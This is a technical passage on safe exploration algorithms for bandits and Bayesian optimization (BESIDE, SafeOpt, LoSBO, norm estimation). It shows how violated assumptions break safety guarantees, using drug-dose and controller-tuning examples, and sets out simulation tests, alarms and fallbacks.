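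BESIDE works in stages, halving its error tolerance each time. In each stage, it first chooses a mix of tests that reduces the uncertainty about the candidates' costs. It then chooses tests that compare their rewards with that of a candidate it can show to be safe. It spends little effort on a candidate once the data clearly show it to be unsafe or worse than a safe alternative.

Camilleri and colleagues illustrate this with three unrelated arms. Arm 1 is safe and has the highest reward. Arm 2 has almost the same reward but is very unsafe, and arm 3 is only slightly unsafe but has a much lower reward. Suppose arm 2's reward is 0.01 lower than arm 1's and it exceeds the safety limit by 0.5. Ignoring constants, rejecting arm 2 for its lower reward would take 1/0.01² = 10,000 observations, while rejecting it as unsafe would take 1/0.5² = 4. BESIDE therefore rejects arm 2 as unsafe and arm 3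 for its lower reward, without determining whether arm 3 is safe.

The tolerance ε matters because no finite amount of data can distinguish an action exactly on the limit from one just above it. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu) considers policies that may choose among several arms at random, and shows that identifying the best safe policy exactly is statistically unstable. Its method, PRUNE, therefore looks for a safe policy whose reward is within ε of the best. The paper proves that the number of tests PRUNE needs is asymptotically optimal, both for unrelated arms and for linear problems. If exceeding the limit even slightly is unacceptable, users can give BESIDE a limit that is lower by ε, but this may exclude the best safe action.

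## Checking that the safety guarantee holds in use

A failure probability of 5 per cent accounts only for bad luck with noisy results. If the guarantee's assumptions are false, the algorithm can play unsafe actions in every run. The table lists the assumptions behind most of the guarantees so far, though no single method needs all of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Sign in the data | Response |
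|---|---|---|---|
| The cost vector has length at most S | The drugs are more toxic than expected | The average cost of an action x is above S‖x‖ | Start with much smaller actions |
| Cost is linear or fits the chosen kernel | Two drugs interact | New combinations keep costing more than predicted | Test weaker versions first, then change the model |
| Cost rises by at most ℓ per unit | Cost jumps near the limit | Two costs differ by more than ℓ times the distance | Take ℓ from physics or simulation |
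| The noise has a spread of at most ρ | Noise grows with the dose | Repeated plays of one action vary too much | Measure the noise at several doses |
| The seed action is safe | New patients are frailer than earlier ones | The seed's own average cost is near or above the limit | Check the records and choose a milder seed |
| Costs do not change over time | Equipment wears out | Recent costs of an action differ from older ones | Discard old data |

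### When the cost vector is longer than assumed

In the two-drug trial, where the limit is 0.5, the algorithm assumes that the cost vector has length at most 1, so it treats every action of length up to 0.5 as safe from the start. Suppose the true vector is (1.2, 0.9), which has length 1.5. An action of length 0.5 can then have a cost as high as 0.75. Half a dose of drug 1 has a cost of 0.6 and half a dose of drug 2 has a cost of 0.45, so if a coin toss decides which of these the first patient gets, the first dose has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe. A smaller δ would not lower this chance, because the algorithm has not used any data yet.

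The algorithm may also be slow to correct the mistake. If ROFUL is exploring drug 1, it keeps giving at least half a dose, which the assumed length implies is safe, until the data rule that dose out. With β = 2 and exact estimates, this takes about 400 patients. After that, it gives the largest dose not yet ruled out, which is still slightly too high. The wrong length also makes the confidence ellipsoid too small, because β should be about 2.5 in this example instead of 2.

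A smaller starting region gives some protection, because actions of length 0.1 are safe unless the cost vector is longer than 5. But each provides 1/25 as much information as an action of length 0.5, so the algorithm needs 25 times as many patients for the same precision.

### Errors that safe trials do not reveal

Testing drugs one at a time cannot reveal an interaction between them. Suppose the cost vector is (0.6, 0.2), but an interaction adds 2x₁x₂ to the cost. The treatment (0.3, 0.5) then has a predicted cost of 0.28 and a true cost of 0.58.

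The trial can test for the interaction at lower doses. At half strength, the predicted cost is 0.14 and the interaction adds 0.075, so the combination is still safe. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.24, about 28 patients are enough for an excess of this size to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. A fifth of full strength is also safe, but the interaction adds only 0.012 there, and the same test needs more than 1,000 patients.

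A slope limit has a similar weakness, because costs may be smooth in the safe region and steep just outside it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step. Over 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks about 22,000-fold if the factor is 0.9999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.0001.

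A slope estimated from safe trials may therefore be far too low. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the slope from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

### Noise, seed actions and changing conditions

Repeating an action 50 times gives the standard deviation of the noise to within about 10 per cent. But testing one action is not enough, because a value measured at the seed action can be too low elsewhere. Tokmak and colleagues point out in their work on noise models that the noise in real tuning problems often depends strongly on the settings being tried.

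The seed action needs enough evidence that it is safe. Suppose the limit on serious side effects is 30 per cent and a hospital has recorded 10 cases among 40 patients on its usual treatment. The observed rate is 25 per cent, but the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is about 36 per cent. With 100 cases among 400 patients, the upper end is about 29 per cent, just below the limit. The extra data help only if the new patients resemble the old ones.

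Changing conditions are harder to handle because old data keep the margin small around an estimate that no longer applies. Suppose 400 patients have received half a dose of drug 1 when the cost of a full dose rises from 0.6 to 0.9. With β = 2, the algorithm certifies 0.63 of a dose, which now costs 0.56. After 100 more patients receive half a dose, the estimated cost of a full dose has risen only to 0.66 and the margin has shrunk, so the algorithm still certifies 0.60 of a dose, which costs 0.54.

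*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. The model can include time, or the algorithm can delete old data, either through resets or by keeping only a window of recent results. With a window of 100 patients, the algorithm in the example would have certified about half a dose before the change, and that dose would have stayed safe afterwards, with a cost of 0.45. The drawback is that the dose is about a fifth lower for as long as nothing changes.

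Resets avoid that drawback if the algorithm can detect the change in time. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Holzapfel and colleagues that combined this kind of event-triggered adaptation with safe tuning on a quadcopter whose dynamics changed.

### Fixed widths and wrong norms in Gaussian process methods

The most detailed evidence on false assumptions concerns SafeOpt and related methods. Their proofs need a confidence width β larger than the assumed limit on the function's norm, a measure of its irregularity, but according to Stenger and colleagues, users in most applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. For example, in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) tuned an industrial positioning system with β = 3 and fixed length-scales. They chose this β because a value of at least 2 is often sufficient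 in practice, which may be true, but the safety proof no longer applies.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, so a constant width of 2 was less than a fifth of the theoretical width. They first tested the confidence bounds alone, on 10,000 data sets per function. On average, the true function left the bounds at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, but this number varied widely between functions. All the data came from a quarter of the input range, so many of these errors may have occurred where there were no data.

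They then ran the algorithms 10,000 times on each function. The versions with the theoretical width used δ = 0.01. Final performance in the table is 100 per cent if the algorithm ends with the best action and 0 if it ends with one exactly on the safety threshold.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
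| SafeOpt, constant β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

On the worst function, the constant width led to violations in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs. With the theoretical width but an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs had violations, although δ allows about 100. The average violation rate over all functions was below 1 per cent, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, not just on average.

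Choosing a very large norm does not solve the problem, because the algorithm may then be unable to certify any useful action. With a norm of 20, twice the true value, more than two thirds of the runs never started for this reason. Even with the correct norm, almost a third did not start.

Assuming a length-scale four times the true one also caused violations. Fiedler and colleagues report them in 12.57 per cent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1 per cent. Using a different type of kernel with the correct length-scale made almost no difference to performance. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues that traced safety violations outside simulations to wrong model settings.

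### Proposed replacements for the norm

Engineers often know roughly how steeply a cost can rise, but Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to use this to set a limit on the norm. For the kernel used earlier, with prior standard deviation s₀ and length-scale h, a norm of B implies a slope of at most Bs₀/h. But a limit on the slope doesn't limit the norm, because a cost that is never steep can still have many small ripples, which give it a very large norm.

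LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), from the same paper, therefore drops the norm from the safety rule. It requires a slope limit ℓ and a limit E on the size of the noise. Written for costs, it certifies an action x′ if some tried action x with measured cost C satisfies

C + E + ℓ‖x − x′‖ ≤ b.

If ℓ and E are correct, every certified action is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process only decides which certified action to try next, so users can adjust β without affecting safety. In the experiments, LoSBO had no safety violations and the best final performance. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit ℓ from the true functions, which nobody can do in a real application. They also do not prove that LoSBO always explores enough to find a good action.

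Another response is to estimate the norm during the run. The 2025 method of Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues generates many random functions that agree with the data and takes a high value from the range of their norms as its estimate. It underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 test functions. In one example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt played unsafe actions when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the optimum in time when it assumed 25. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum.

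With the paper's settings, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only about 89 per cent (0.9 × 0.99), because the norm estimate may fail with probability 0.1 and the confidence bounds with probability 0.01. The guarantee requires the norms of the true function and the random functions to come from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function.

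Without such a belief, a finite number of measurements can only give a lower bound on the norm, because the function could take any values between the measured points. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, assume extra smoothness and study how the norm of the fitted function grows as the measurements become denser. Suppose the squared norm is 20, then 23, then 24.5 as the spacing halves. If the increases keep halving, the limit is 26 and the norm is about 5.1. If the norm grows without limit, the function does not fit the kernel. The method needs noise-free measurements at points already known to be safe, so it suits a simulator better than a trial with patients.

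In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) simulate many functions that agree with the data and take the highest and lowest simulated values at each action as the bounds, without using a norm or a slope limit. The functions may contain jumps if the user's model includes them. The method tuned a real pendulum over 20 iterations without a violation. Its guarantee depends on whether the simulated functions resemble the real one, which 20 safe iterations cannot establish.

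### Testing the whole algorithm in simulation

Every method relies on some assumption that the data cannot fully confirm, so users should test how the algorithm behaves when that assumption does not hold exactly.

1. Fix the settings for the real run, including β, the assumed limits and the seed action.
2. Choose the worst costs, noise and changes over time that experts consider plausible, including some that break the algorithm's assumptions.
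3. For each case, simulate many complete runs and count those with at least one unsafe action. The true expected costs are known in a simulation, so noise does not affect the count.
4. Compare the count for each case with δ.

With δ = 0.05 and 200 runs, a valid guarantee implies an average of at most 10 failed runs, though chance can easily raise the count to 15. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, a count of 25 or more would occur less than once in 30,000 tests, so a count that high indicates a fault in the assumptions, the settings or the code. In the two-drug trial with a true cost vector of (1.2, 0.9) and half doses chosen by coin toss, almost all 200 runs would fail within ten patients.

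A low failure count is less conclusive. No failures in 200 runs is consistent with a failure rate of about 1.5 per cent. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to support a δ of 0.01, and about three million to support a δ of one in a million.

The choice of cases matters more than the number of runs. Pooling the results for Fiedler and colleagues' 100 functions would have made an assumed norm of 2.5 look acceptable. Tests with costs generated from the algorithm's own kernel can reveal a width that is too small or a coding error, but not a wrong kernel. Making the costs depart further from the assumptions until failures begin shows how much error in those assumptions the algorithm can tolerate.

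### Logging margins and raising an alarm

In use, the algorithm should log each action, the upper bound U_t on its expected cost computed before the play, the certified margin b − U_t and the measured cost C_t. The best safe action is often close to the limit, so a small certified margin is not in itself a warning, but it does mean that the decision can tolerate little error. For example, if an action of length 0.5 has a margin of 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the cost vector can change the expected cost by 0.1, which is the whole margin.

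The more useful warning is that measured costs are too high for the logged bounds. If the bounds and the noise limit are correct, the sum of C_t − U_t over n rounds exceeds

ρ√(2n log(1/α))

with probability at most α. This holds for one check at a planned time. For several checks, the user can divide α among them.

In the failed two-drug trial, the algorithm treats 0.5 as the upper bound for half a dose of drug 1, but the true cost is 0.6, so the excess averages 0.1 per patient. With ρ = 0.24 and α = 0.01, the alarm triggers after about 53 patients on this dose, while the confidence ellipsoid takes about 400 to rule the dose out. Both are too late to protect the first patients, but the alarm is faster because it tests a single claim, whereas the ellipsoid has to be correct in all directions and all rounds.

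A single measured cost above the limit does not break a requirement on expected cost, but it may still trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest avoiding such false alarms in LoSBO by setting E to twice the largest possible noise. If the limit is 0.5 and the noise is at most 0.05, setting E to 0.1 ensures that newly certified actions have true costs of at most 0.45, so their measured costs never exceed 0.5.

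### When to stop and where to return

An algorithm can stop exploring when further trials are unlikely to change its choice. The noise method of Tokmak and colleagues stops when the confidence intervals of all remaining candidates are narrower than a chosen tolerance. It then returns the certified action with the highest lower bound on reward.

Stopping when results no longer change is riskier. In one noise-free simulation by Zagorowska and colleagues, the algorithm repeated a known safe setting, got the same result and stopped after two iterations. Its final error score was 20, compared with 5.7 in similar runs that continued. Running a fixed number of trials avoids this problem but may waste some trials.

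After an alarm, the algorithm should return to the seed action, not the best action found so far, because the evidence for the latter comes from the model now in doubt. The seed is a safe choice only if the evidence for it still holds. If conditions may have changed, the user needs another fallback, such as giving no drug or switching off the machine. Playing the seed at regular intervals throughout the run provides recent data for judging whether it is still safe.

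The fallback must also still work when the alarm goes off. A website can restore its old page at once, but a drone that is already unstable may not recover even if its old settings are restored. Systems like drones need a backup controller that takes over before they reach a dangerous state.

Before restarting, the user should find out which assumption failed. Discarding old data helps if conditions changed, but it does not correct a wrong kernel or a slope limit that is too low. Each restart also adds another chance of failure. Four runs with δ = 0.05 each have a combined failure probability of up to 20 per cent, so a user who wants 5 per cent overall and allows for three restarts should set δ to 0.0125 from the beginning.
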